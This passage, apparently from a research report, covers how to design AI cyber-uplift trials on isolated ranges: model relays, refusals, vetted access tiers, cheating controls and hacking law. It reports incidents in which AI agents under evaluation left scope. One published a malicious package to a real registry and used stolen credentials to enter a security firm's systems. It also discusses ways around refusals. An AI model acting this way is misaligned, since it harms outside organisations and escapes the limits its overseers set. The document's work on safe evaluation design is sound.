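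After the trial, researchers should delete the clones and start boxes, wipe the disks, close any cloud accounts and cancel every password that staff used. Single-use infrastructure, which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend where possible, makes this easier. Because deletion destroys evidence, researchers should first check the edge sensor's log for the whole trial, and keep any copy involved in an incident until the investigation ends. They should keep the baseline image and the attack records for longer, because other researchers may need to check the result. Those records will contain working malicious files, so they belong in encrypted storage where nobody can run one by accident.

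### What is different with people

The network controls are the same whether a person or an AI agent is attacking. In both cases, a host with a route out of the range is dangerous, and so is using a real company's name for a fictional one.

People are easier to warn than models because they can attend a briefing, sign an agreement and ask whether a strange machine is part of the exercise. They may also notice absurdities that a model explains away. While trying to publish its package, Mythos 5 looked for an email account, then a phone number to register the account, then money to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an evaluation.

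Supervisors can question participants after an alarm, but they can't see what participants were thinking at the time. Anthropic could read its models' written reasoning to see when each one noted that its target was real. For people, the nearest equivalents are GAMBiT's notes and hourly questionnaires, which would probably miss a brief doubt.

Participants also bring devices that researchers don't control. A phone can give the start box a wireless internet connection, and a participant can carry a malicious file home on a memory stick. In a supervised room, researchers can lock phones away, disable the start box's wireless hardware and block its USB ports. These measures also make it harder for control participants to consult a commercial chatbot.

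Remote trials are riskier. If participants join the range's network directly from their own computers, those computers become possible targets, and each one may connect the range to a home network and the internet. It is safer to give them a remote desktop that sends them only the start box's display and sends back only their keystrokes, with file transfer and the shared clipboard turned off. Participants could still photograph the screen or copy a short program by hand, so a remote trial depends more on their honesty than a trial in a supervised room does.

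If the AI arm uses agents, the trial has risks from both the participant and the agent. The agent may contact thousands of machines while the participant is reading its last message, and the participant may approve a command without understanding what it will do. Briefing the participant doesn't give the agent the rules, so researchers should also put the list of permitted addresses in the agent's standard instructions and enforce it at the firewall in case the agent ignores it.

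## Giving the AI-assisted group a model inside an isolated network

A safe range has no connection to the outside, but most frontier models run only on their developers' servers. A participant attacking the insurance firm can't consult one unless some information leaves the range. Researchers can have the participant carry that information out by hand, send it through a single guarded connection, or host a model inside the range instead. They must also decide whether the model only gives advice or runs commands itself. These decisions affect both the trial's safety and what it measures.

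### Four ways to connect a model

The simplest arrangement is a chat window on a separate computer with internet access but no link to the range. The participant reads an error message on the start box, types it into the chat, and types the suggested command back into the start box. The model can still search the web, but it can't examine a program from the file server because the participant can't retype a compiled file. Participants could photograph the start box's screen with a study phone, which would save typing its output into the chat. They would probably use the phone, since 60% of the AI arm in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* uploaded images for the models to analyse.

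A second option is a *relay*, a small server at the edge of the range that passes on requests to the model and nothing else. It would handle each request as follows:

1. It checks that the request comes from an AI-arm start box and that the session is running.
2. It sets the model version and removes any option that lets the model use the web.
3. It adds the trial's login credential, which participants never see, and forwards the request to the provider's address.
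4. It stores the request, the reply, the time and the name of the model that answered.

The second step closes an easily overlooked gap. If the model can open web pages, a participant can ask it to visit an address, and the provider's servers will contact that address. The sensor at the edge of the range would detect only an ordinary model request. Even without web tools, range data can still reach the provider, because a relay can't reliably detect a stolen file pasted into a question.

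Researchers can avoid both problems by hosting an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, inside the range. Nothing has to leave the range, and the model version stays fixed. But the hardware is expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory just to load, which would take at least seven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. An open-weight model may also be weaker than a closed one. In the July tests on The Last Ones, the best open-weight model finished one attempt in ten, compared with seven in ten for the best closed model.

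In the last arrangement, an agent runs commands on the start box. The agent needs either a relay or a model inside the range, so this arrangement has the risks of whichever one researchers choose. Liu and colleagues built software that runs different agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, through a common interface and controls which model each agent can reach. A trial with people could use a similar setup, with a window where the participant gives the agent instructions.

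| Arrangement | What can cross the boundary | What researchers can log | Whose situation it resembles | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on a separate computer | What the participant retypes or photographs | Chats and commands, in separate records | A beginner with a chatbot | Direct access to the range and most of its files |
| Relay | Anything that fits in a request | Every request and reply | An ordinary user of a commercial model | Web search and other tools on the provider's servers |
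| Open-weight model inside | Nothing | Everything, including the model's settings | An attacker avoiding commercial providers | Live web search, and any ability that only closed models have |
| Agent on the start box | Whatever the agent reads, if it uses a relay | Instructions, commands and their output | An attacker with current agent software | Web search, unless researchers provide a substitute |

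Good logs let researchers study how people used the model as well as whether they succeeded. At the in-person contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the organisers gave players a purpose-built assistant that recorded 2,299 messages. They used these to study whether the person or the AI decided the next step, and how that changed over time. A separate chat computer can supply the same messages, but researchers must then match them to the start box's command history by timestamp.

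### How the arrangement changes the treatment

Copying by hand takes time that the control arm doesn't lose. Participants in the biology trial sent an average of 23 prompts in each four-hour session. At that rate, someone would send 46 in eight hours, and if each exchange took two minutes of copying, they would lose about an hour and a half.

This loss could greatly reduce the measured uplift. In the earlier example of a model that halves everyone's time, 20% of people finish unaided within 8 hours and 50% within 16, so the uplift at 8 hours is 30 percentage points. If participants spend an hour and a half copying, they have 6.5 useful hours left, equivalent to 13 hours of unaided work. Linear interpolation between the two rates suggests that about 39% would finish, so the uplift would fall to 19 points even though the model's advice was equally good.

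Using an agent removes the copying but changes the participant's job. People in the control arm break into the network themselves, while those in the AI arm set goals, approve commands and decide whether the agent is stuck. The comparison is still fair, because a real attacker can also supervise an agent. But it measures how well people supervise an agent and how capable the agent is, more than whether the model's explanations help a person.

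The approval setting and the number of agents also affect how much a participant can do. An agent that needs approval for every command stops whenever the participant looks away, and a participant running five agents can try five routes at once. Researchers should keep both settings the same for all participants and log whether each command was issued by the participant or by an agent.

The best arrangement is the one that the attackers of concern would use, but it isn't obvious which that is. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports a survey of 29 people who had entered an Austrian hacking contest. Of these, 52% used AI for individual tasks such as coding, and only 10% (about three people) used autonomous agents. The sample is small, and habits are changing quickly. Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent could solve in under an hour what people with chatbots mostly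 couldn't solve in eight, so a chat-only trial would probably underestimate the present risk. An agent working through a relay therefore seems the better default.

### Keeping everything else equal

If the AI arm gets a second computer for the chat window, the control arm should get one too, with the same screen. Otherwise part of the measured uplift could come from the second screen, which lets participants read a manual while they work on the start box. Both arms also need the same attack tools. If the agent's software comes with a network scanner, researchers should install that scanner on every start box.

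Web access is harder to equalise because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that these summaries, and AI-generated web pages, can expose control participants to AI. One common solution it describes is to allow only the kind of online resources that existed in 2023. The biology trial blocked AI summaries and all known AI sites for its control arm, through both the study laptops and the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them, and they couldn't use email or messaging.

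The AI arm had the same web resources plus the models. This is the right comparison for most purposes, since people with a chatbot still use search engines. In a range, both arms can search either the web on a separate laptop or a frozen library of manuals inside the range. If the relay removes the model's own web search, the library can partly replace it, as long as the control arm can search the library too.

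Researchers still have to decide what to compare the model with. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so any measured benefit is relative to some earlier tool. For a range, the natural comparison is the free scanners and attack programs that a person without AI could download, because a control group with only a command line would make the model look more useful than it is.

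Skill with AI also matters, because people who have never used a chatbot may get little out of one. In the biology trial, all 153 participants received four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to arms. Training everyone first means that the arms don't differ in training and that anyone put off by it leaves before assignment. A range trial could do the same, using practice tasks unrelated to the target.

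Researchers can't hide from participants which arm they are in. Those without the model may feel disadvantaged and try less hard, which would inflate the measured uplift. In the biology trial, control participants became more convinced over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it did. However, the control arm showed little sign of giving up. Twelve of its 76 members missed the attendance target, compared with 13 of the 77 in the AI arm. Researchers paid everyone by the hour, which probably helped.

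### Versions, usage limits and outages

A model can change during a trial while keeping the same name. Paskov and colleagues quote a researcher on a cybersecurity study who began to see many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, and could no longer get the earlier version. The biology trial changed models openly, giving the AI arm GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. If both arms take part throughout, such a change doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result applies to a mixture of models.

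Researchers should ask the provider for a dated model version that will stay available until the last session, and check the retirement schedule themselves. OpenAI, for example, plans to remove a preview of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model on 1 February 2027, so a trial using it would lose access to the model if sessions ran past that date. Sending the same 50 test requests every morning would help catch unannounced changes. If the model refused 5 of them last week and 15 today, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

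The model can also change during a session. OpenAI says it may route a request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of abuse, so some participants could briefly get a different model from the rest. The relay should record which model answered each request, if the provider reports it. Subscription plans carry a similar risk. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that on two of the company's paid plans, users can use only half of their weekly allowance on the strongest models before they have to pay extra or switch models.

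Paying for each request avoids weekly allowances but requires a realistic budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so one such run for each of 50 participants would cost $8,400. Half of runs would cost more than the median, so the limit per person should be well above $168. Providers may cap how many requests one account can send per minute. If 20 participants' agents share an account, one busy participant can slow down the other 19, so each should have a reserved share.

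During an outage, people in the AI arm work under the control arm's conditions, so researchers should treat it like any other equipment failure and give back the lost time. If a participant's agent wastes its budget on a pointless scan, researchers should not increase it, because a real attacker would bear that loss too.

### Refusals and which version the trial measures

Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial for AISI had a model refuse to answer them. Of those, 40% (a fifth of the AI arm, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. They say the refusals made participants less efficient. The refusals may also have affected novices and technical participants differently, since a beginner who doesn't know another way to ask may give up.

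Refusals are part of the treatment when a trial measures the public model, but an obstacle when it measures what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. If 30% of people succeed without AI, 40% with the public model, and 55% with a version that rarely refuses, the uplift is 10 percentage points for the public model and 25 for the other version. A government deciding whether today's product is safe to sell needs the first figure, while one worried about stolen models or new ways around the safeguards needs the second. A report that gives only one figure should make clear which it is.

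A trial can include both versions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that used both the standard Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer without refusing. The trial had 30 experts in three arms and found no significant uplift, but with about ten people per arm, it could have detected only a very large effect. The much larger biology trial used models with their safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and replies) turned off, so its result doesn't describe the public products.

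The same request can get different answers depending on the account's access level. In OpenAI's example, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a known flaw. An ordinary account gets either a warning that the chat was flagged or an offer of defensive help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. Vetted users doing authorised security work face fewer of these blocks. If some AI-arm participants used vetted accounts and others didn't, the arm would contain two treatments.

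What participants tell the model matters for the same reason. A model may help someone who explains that the insurance firm is fictional and the attack is authorised, but refuse someone who only asks how to get into a payments server. Researchers should decide whether the standard instructions mention the exercise, and use the same wording for everyone. Mentioning it is more honest and will probably reduce refusals. It also makes the result less representative of a criminal using the public model, although a criminal could falsely claim to be taking part in an authorised exercise.

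### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Both companies now offer vetted security users models with fewer refusals. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. As of late 2026, individuals can apply for the Blue tier, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. The Red tier is only for organisations and covers advanced authorised testing. Users need it for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two models that solved Zero Energy.

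Even after approval, users have to enable the reduced refusals for each request, and some requests that omit the setting get the standard safeguards. Researchers could therefore report results for a less restricted model when participants had been using the ordinary one. Some refusals remain even with the setting on, so before every session researchers should test the relay with requests that the two versions answer differently.

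Anthropic's programme has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
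| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

An attack on the insurance firm would fall under Red Team Access. Its limit of 75 users is high enough for an AI arm of 50, but every user must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks. Administrators count towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit, so adding one user too many could cut off the whole AI arm in the middle of a session.

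Neither programme is well suited to recruited participants. OpenAI forbids customers from extending Daybreak to "external users", including through a proxy such as a relay. Anthropic approves internal use by default and doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Novices recruited from an advertisement hardly resemble the professionals these terms describe, though a university might argue that they are temporary members of its research team.

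The safest course is a written agreement with the provider that specifically covers the trial. It should name the model version and safeguard level, allow participants to use the model through the relay, and specify who may read the chats. Both programmes normally involve some data retention, and an earlier version of Anthropic's page mentions human review of automated safety flags, so the agreement also has to keep the range's details confidential. Researchers should start arranging this months ahead, because approval isn't guaranteed and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

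The agreement should also cover the range's objective. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion and physical-world damage. Taking an accounts file from a fictional insurer doesn't seem to fall under any of these, but encrypting every machine and demanding a ransom might, even though nobody would be harmed. An open-weight model avoids most of these difficulties, although researchers still need to read its licence.

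### Control participants who use AI secretly

Secret AI use in the control arm reduces the measured uplift. If the true success rates are 50% with the model and 30% without it, and a fifth of the control arm secretly gets the same help, the control arm's rate rises to 34% and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 16. Detecting a 16-point uplift takes about 145 people per arm, compared with 90 for 20 points.

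Cheating in the control arm lowers the measured uplift more if the secret tool is better than the official one. Suppose the AI arm has a slow chat window, while the fifth of the control arm that cheats uses an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The control arm's success rate becomes 42%, and the measured uplift is only 8 points. A sealed range makes this unlikely because an outside agent can't reach the start box. A control participant with a hidden phone can get advice, but still has to type every command.

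Contests show how tempting it is to use AI when nobody is watching. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of records from picoCTF, an educational contest. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge was between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years, and 5 minutes in 2026. The top 50 teams finished with the same score. Kearns and colleagues couldn't see which tools people used on each challenge, but they consider AI the most plausible main cause of these changes. Some logs also showed automated scans and wrong answers arriving faster than a person could send them.

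Supervision seems to reduce the problem considerably. In the biology trial, where people worked on study laptops in a supervised laboratory, only 4 of the 76 control participants admitted using AI, and only occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Others may have kept quiet, but even if eight had used AI and all got the full benefit, a 20-point uplift would shrink by only about 2 points.

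Locking phones away removes only one way for the control group to reach a chatbot. Separate rooms stop the AI group from passing on advice, and managed laptops can block AI sites and prevent participants from installing software. Researchers can use traffic logs to find attempts to reach blocked sites and visits to new AI services missing from the blocklist. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the logs usually record which site someone visited but not what they asked. Allowing only approved sites is stricter, but it also removes material that a real attacker could find.

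These precautions don't work overnight, because a control participant can describe the insurance firm to a chatbot at home. If a trial has to last two days, researchers can compare each participant's first actions on the second morning with where they stopped the night before. A sudden jump to the jobs server would be suspicious but not proof of AI use, since some people solve problems overnight on their own.

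Paying participants by the hour, with a bonus for following the rules, gives them less reason to cheat than offering a large prize for reaching the objective. Paskov and colleagues also suggest an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

Another suggestion in the interviews is to remove people who broke the rules, but the main analysis should keep them in the control arm because those who turn to AI may be the ones who were stuck. A second estimate can adjust for the AI use they admit to. If a fifth of the control arm got the full benefit of the model, dividing the measured 16 points by 0.8 recovers the true effect of 20. This correction depends on participants reporting honestly how often they cheated and how much it helped.

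## Legal authorization for the targets and the people who attack them

Participants in both arms do things to the insurance firm's network that would be crimes if the firm were real. *Authorization* makes these acts lawful. It is permission to attack a system, granted for a stated scope by someone entitled to grant it. If the person who signs has no authority over the servers, or a participant attacks a machine outside the scope, the attack is unauthorized, even if it happens during a trial with a worthwhile research question.

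### The British rule

Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. The maximum sentence is two years.

Permission to read files doesn't automatically cover deleting them. It is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer with the intent to impair it, or while being reckless about impairing it. Consent to such an act must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and can decide whether the act may happen. A document that only lets participants "access" the jobs server could therefore leave them open to prosecution if an exploit crashes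 it.

The insurer is fictional, so it can't consent to the attacks. A researcher who borrows servers from a university's computing department may not be entitled to consent either. Participants who believed the researcher's signature was valid would lack the knowledge that the offence requires. A researcher who knew it was invalid would be in a worse position, because causing an unauthorised act counts as doing it under the offence that carries up to ten years in prison.

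The Act also makes it an offence to make or supply a program or data intending that somebody will use it for computer misuse, or to supply it believing that such use is likely. Loading a start box with attack software for an authorised trial is therefore lawful. But if a participant says he plans to try an exploit on his old employer, a supervisor who then gives him a copy faces a serious risk of prosecution. Publishing the trial's working exploits is harder to judge, because one reader in thousands may well misuse them and the Act may or may not count that as "likely".

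### American and European law

The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, covers seven categories of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The two most relevant to a range are obtaining information from a "protected computer" and damaging one, both without authorization. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so stopping a service counts.

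A protected computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in practice covers nearly every machine on the internet. A permanently sealed range might fall outside the definition. Researchers shouldn't rely on that possibility, because the accident they most need to prevent is an attack on somebody else's connected machine.

The CFAA also punishes people who have permission to use a computer but exceed it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't exceeded his access when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate for private reasons, because he was entitled to obtain that record through that computer. The test is whether the person may access that part of the computer. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks this law by taking a file from X, but not by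 taking one from Y for a bad reason.

This test is hard to apply to a range. A password normally marks a system as off limits to outsiders, but range participants have permission to get around passwords, so a locked server might be a target or might belong to the organisers. The written scope has to mark the boundary, but the Supreme Court left open whether contracts and policies can make access unauthorized or only technical barriers can. If a GAMBiT participant had entered a machine that only the briefing put off limits, it would have been uncertain whether the access was legally authorized. Also blocking the off-limits addresses at the firewall removes most of that doubt.

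Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right", at least when the attacker gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. Access is without right if neither national law nor anyone with rights in the system permits it. The directive's preamble lists people whom a company assigns to test its security among those who should not be criminally liable. The directive also requires an offence covering tools, which is narrower than the British one because the person must intend the tool to be used for an attack.

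Member states can go further than the directive. Portugal's Cybercrime Law of 2009 punishes unauthorised access even if the attacker didn't have to bypass any protection. If a participant in Lisbon accessed a database outside the range without authorisation, the lack of a password would not be a defence.

### What good-faith protections add

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, last updated in May 2022, directs US prosecutors to decline a hacking case if the evidence shows *good-faith security research*. The person must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that class of device or service safer. In its announcement, the department warned that calling something research does not excuse acting in bad faith, such as finding flaws in order to extort the owner.

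An uplift trial doesn't fit this definition well, because its purpose is to measure how much a model helps people, not to find flaws in the insurance firm's software. This doesn't matter on a properly authorised range, because people who attack a machine with its owner's permission don't need to justify it as good-faith research. It would matter if an attack escaped to a stranger's server and the researchers tried to defend it that way.

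The policy is also only guidance for federal prosecutors, so a defendant can't enforce it in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that it doesn't affect civil claims under the CFAA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy doesn't address state anti-hacking laws, some of which are even broader.

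Britain has been moving slowly towards a statutory defence. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). Two months later, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), he described the government's review of the Act as ongoing. The opposition proposed a clause that would have given ministers 12 months to review the need for a defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

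The King's Speech in May 2026 placed reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a National Security Bill, as Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports. The CyberUp Campaign will judge the bill by whether it contains a "clear, workable statutory defence", according to its *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

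A bill with a similar name reached Parliament on 9 June, but the powers that Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes concern bodies that work for hostile states. No new defence for security researchers appears to have become law by early October 2026, so British researchers should plan without one.

Portugal went further with Decree-Law 125/2025, under which good-faith security work can escape punishment even without the owner's explicit permission. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) lists some of the conditions. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or overload a service, and they must delete any data within ten days after the problem is fixed. A participant who accidentally attacked a real Portuguese insurer while trying to steal an accounts file would probably fail the first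 condition.

The campaign also lists Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta and the United States as places that protect such work. These protections differ considerably, as the limits of the American policy show, so researchers who recruit in several countries can't assume that one country's exemption will apply in another.

### Whose permission researchers need

The range owner's consent settles whether the attacks are authorised under computer misuse law, but other organisations can have rights in the hardware, software or design. Breaking a contract with them is usually not a crime, but it can end a trial halfway through or lead to a lawsuit.

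| Whose permission | Why it matters | What researchers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Range owner | Only someone entitled to control the machines can permit the attack | Whether the person signing has that authority |
| Hosting cloud | The attack runs on the provider's equipment | The provider's rules on penetration testing |
| Commercial range platform | It may own both the servers and the scenario | Whether recruited participants and AI agents may use the range |
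| Software licensors | A licence may restrict trial copies, reverse engineering or published test results | The licence for every product, including the monitoring software |
| A real company whose network the range copies | Its data, staff records and designs may be confidential | A written agreement, and the removal of every working credential |

A copy of a real network is the most sensitive kind of target. If the insurance firm were modelled on a real one, the researchers could lack permission to show participants the real firm's customer records, even if they owned every server in the range. A copied password might also work on the real system. Even with the company's agreement, it is safer to copy the network's layout and invent its contents.

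Under their 2025 policies, the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers attack their own rented machines without asking first, within limits. Google required that tests affect only the customer's own projects. Microsoft banned denial-of-service tests, which try to overload a system. Amazon banned flooding a service with requests, and allowed testing without notice only on a list of its services. Providers revise these policies, so researchers should check them before renting machines and keep a dated copy.

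Amazon also required prior approval for any test that includes *command and control*, the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to compromised machines. A range like AISI's The Last Ones, whose attack path includes a command-and-control system, would probably have needed approval. The insurance firm might have needed it too, if participants were likely to install a program on the jobs server to receive commands from the start box.

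None of these policies lets a customer attack the provider. A participant who broke through the hypervisor of a rented machine would be attacking something outside the authorised targets, even if the insurance firm's scope document listed every virtual machine. The provider may also mistake an authorised attack for a real one and suspend the account, which would stop every participant. Telling the provider about the trial is therefore sensible even when its rules don't require notice.

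Dedicated servers at a university avoid the cloud rules, but the computing department still has to agree, and the organisation that supplies the university's internet connection may have to as well. AI model providers have their own terms, which need a separate agreement.

### When an attack leaves the range

Permission to attack systems in the range does not cover systems outside it. If an attack goes beyond the range, the legal consequences depend on what the person knew, and they are clearer for people than for AI agents.

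Suppose that the staff wiki contacts its maker's real server to check for updates, because somebody left a route open. The check is harmless and the maker expects it, but a participant who controls the wiki could use the route to attack the server. The range owner can't consent on the maker's behalf, so a participant who attacked the server knowing it was real would clearly be committing an offence in Britain or the United States.

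The law is less certain if the participant only sends requests that break the maker's terms of use. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it remains unclear whether terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter can close a "gate" under the CFAA, and predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly. Under their own policy, federal prosecutors don't bring cases based solely on violations of the terms of a service open to the public.

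In Anthropic's incidents, a document in the fictional company told new developers to install a package that didn't exist in the real public registry, and the model created a malicious package by that name there. Anyone can open an account with the registry, so uploading a package is different from breaking in. But the package then took credentials from a security company's scanner, and the model used them to enter more of that company's systems. A defendant might argue that the company accepted the risk of running this package because it had chosen to run unknown packages, but the company had not agreed to let anybody use its credentials.

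If a participant mistypes an address and attacks a stranger's machine, British law protects them as long as they believe the machine is part of the range, because they don't know that the access is unauthorised. That protection ends once a supervisor tells them about the mistake. The CFAA's main offences require intentional access, and the Department of Justice requires its prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That requirement doesn't bind state prosecutors or private claimants, who can argue for a looser reading.

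The owner of the stranger's machine can also sue. A common type of CFAA claim requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating counts. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for range engineers, 50 hours of checking logs would be enough, even if the participant had damaged nothing. The owner would still have to prove that the participant violated the CFAA, which is difficult if the participant made an honest mistake. A claim that the researchers were negligent in leaving the network route open seems more likely to succeed, although negligence rules differ between states and countries.

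The hardest questions arise when an AI agent leaves the authorised scope and nobody notices. Prosecutors can't charge the agent, so they would have to look for a responsible person or organisation. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a participant who starts an agent might be said to cause its acts, but they are guilty only if they know those acts are unauthorised. Even the offence that covers reckless impairment requires this knowledge, so carelessness isn't enough.

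The argument is about what counts as knowing. If a participant saw a note like Claude Opus 4.7's that the target was real, and told the agent to continue, a prosecutor would have good evidence that the participant knew. It is much less clear that anyone knew if the note was in a log that nobody had opened. After the Anthropic incidents, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to prepare for such cases without waiting for a settled legal framework.

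Negligence would again be the more likely basis for a lawsuit. The victim couldn't sue under the CFAA for negligent software design and would have to use other law. After its incidents, Anthropic wrote that checking every internet route before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented them or made them less likely. The victim could cite those measures to show what a careful research team would have done. It is unclear whether a court would hold a small university trial to that standard.

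### Participants and tools that cross borders

When a participant joins from another country, more than one country's law may apply. Britain has jurisdiction if either the attacker or the target computer is there. It can also prosecute a British national for an attack committed in another country if the act is a crime there too. The CFAA covers computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communication.

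Suppose a participant in Lisbon attacks a range in London. The owner's consent prevents an offence under British law, and the directive's definition leads to the same result in Portugal. If the participant reaches a hospital's network in Ohio instead, authorities in at least two countries could investigate, and which of them would act depends more on practice than on law. Each country's treatment of attack tools on the participant's own laptop is also less certain, which is another reason to keep the tools on a start box in London.

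Sending the tools abroad may require an export licence. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, restrict certain products related to *intrusion software*, which evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or run outside commands. The restrictions apply mainly to systems that create, deliver or control such software and to technology for developing it. An individual exploit is generally not restricted, but a commercial command-and-control program may be.

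Under US rules, showing controlled source code or technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the US. Officials call this a *deemed export*. Permanent residents are exempt. Just letting someone run a compiled program normally doesn't count. Published software, including most free attack tools, is usually outside these rules.

Since 2022, an American licence exception has also allowed many exports of cybersecurity products without individual approval. It excludes embargoed countries such as Iran and restricts exports to government users in a longer list of countries. Exporters can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the product against a system without its owner's permission. The range's written authorization is therefore also useful evidence that an export meets this condition.

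British and EU export controls depend mainly on where the software goes, not on who sees it. Giving a controlled program to a Brazilian student in a London laboratory is normally not an export, but emailing it to a participant in Brazil is. Remote desktop access is harder to classify because the program stays in London while the participant uses it from abroad. Researchers should ask their institution's export office before assuming that such access is exempt.

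The AI arm also raises an unsettled legal question, because a model might release controlled technology by explaining to a foreign participant an unpublished way to develop intrusion software, even if neither the participant nor the researchers knew it could. American rules exempt the results of research that a university intends to publish, but that exemption may not cover a trial that keeps its attack records secret for security reasons.

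Putting only published tools on the start box is a better solution than excluding every foreign national. Both arms then have the same lawful tools, and only the model's answers need specialist advice. Excluding foreign nationals would avoid some of these problems, but it could be unlawful discrimination and would leave out people the study may need.

### What to put in writing

A written authorization specifies what participants may attack and gives the researchers evidence if something goes wrong. For the insurance firm, it could include the following terms.

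| Term | Example for the insurance firm |
|---|---|
| Authority | The head of computing, who controls the servers, gives permission to the named participants and to AI agents acting on their instructions |
| Targets | The ten machines and the collection machine in each participant's own copy, listed by address |
| Dates | 9 am to 5 pm on two named days |
| Methods | Gaining access, guessing passwords, running exploits, changing files and removing the accounts file, including any crashes these cause |
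| Exclusions | Other participants' copies, the hypervisor, the management network, real people, deliberate flooding and every address not listed |
| Stop contact | A named supervisor and a telephone number, with a duty to stop if an unfamiliar system appears |
| Data handling | No files or tools leave the room, and researchers keep the logs in encrypted storage until a stated date |
| Incident notice | A named person informs any outside owner within 24 hours and preserves the relevant logs |

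The list of targets should give addresses, because permission for "the insurance firm's network" would leave participants guessing which machines belong to it. The list of methods also has to match the objective. If participants must remove a file, permission only to "identify vulnerabilities" doesn't cover the task.

Researchers should keep the rules of the trial separate from the authorization. A control participant who secretly uses a chatbot has broken the rules, but the range owner has no reason to make that a possible crime. It could become one if the authorization depended on following every instruction, because the participant's access to the range might then count as unauthorized.

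It is risky to rely on permission ending automatically when a participant does something wrong. The Department of Justice won't charge someone with exceeding authorized access on the theory that a contract automatically withdrew their permission. But it treats access as unauthorized once the owner has expressly revoked permission and the person has received and understood the message. A supervisor who wants a participant to stop should therefore tell them clearly, record the time and cut off their access.

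The duty to notify outsiders needs particular care because the victim may not have noticed anything, as in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three incidents. Lowenstein Sandler observes that the party that caused the harm held the main record of it. The firm suggests that contracts with model providers, test suppliers and hosting platforms should require notice of incidents that start in one organisation's systems and reach another's. A university that rents its range should also have a right to the supplier's logs, because it may otherwise be unable to tell a victim what its participants did.

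## Ethics review and the treatment of participants

The head of computing can authorize an attack on the insurance firm's jobs server because they control it, but that authority doesn't extend to the participants. Legal permission therefore doesn't settle whether researchers may record someone's keystrokes for eight hours, plant misleading files to see how they react, or help them learn to break into networks. Only the participants can consent to these things, and an ethics board should first decide whether it is reasonable to ask them.

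### What an ethics board examines

The US regulations known as the *Common Rule* govern federally funded research on human subjects. They apply when researchers obtain data about a living person by interacting with them or intervening in their life. *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012), a set of ethical guidelines for computer research, points out that intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes. An uplift trial clearly qualifies, because researchers decide which participants get a model and record what all of them do.

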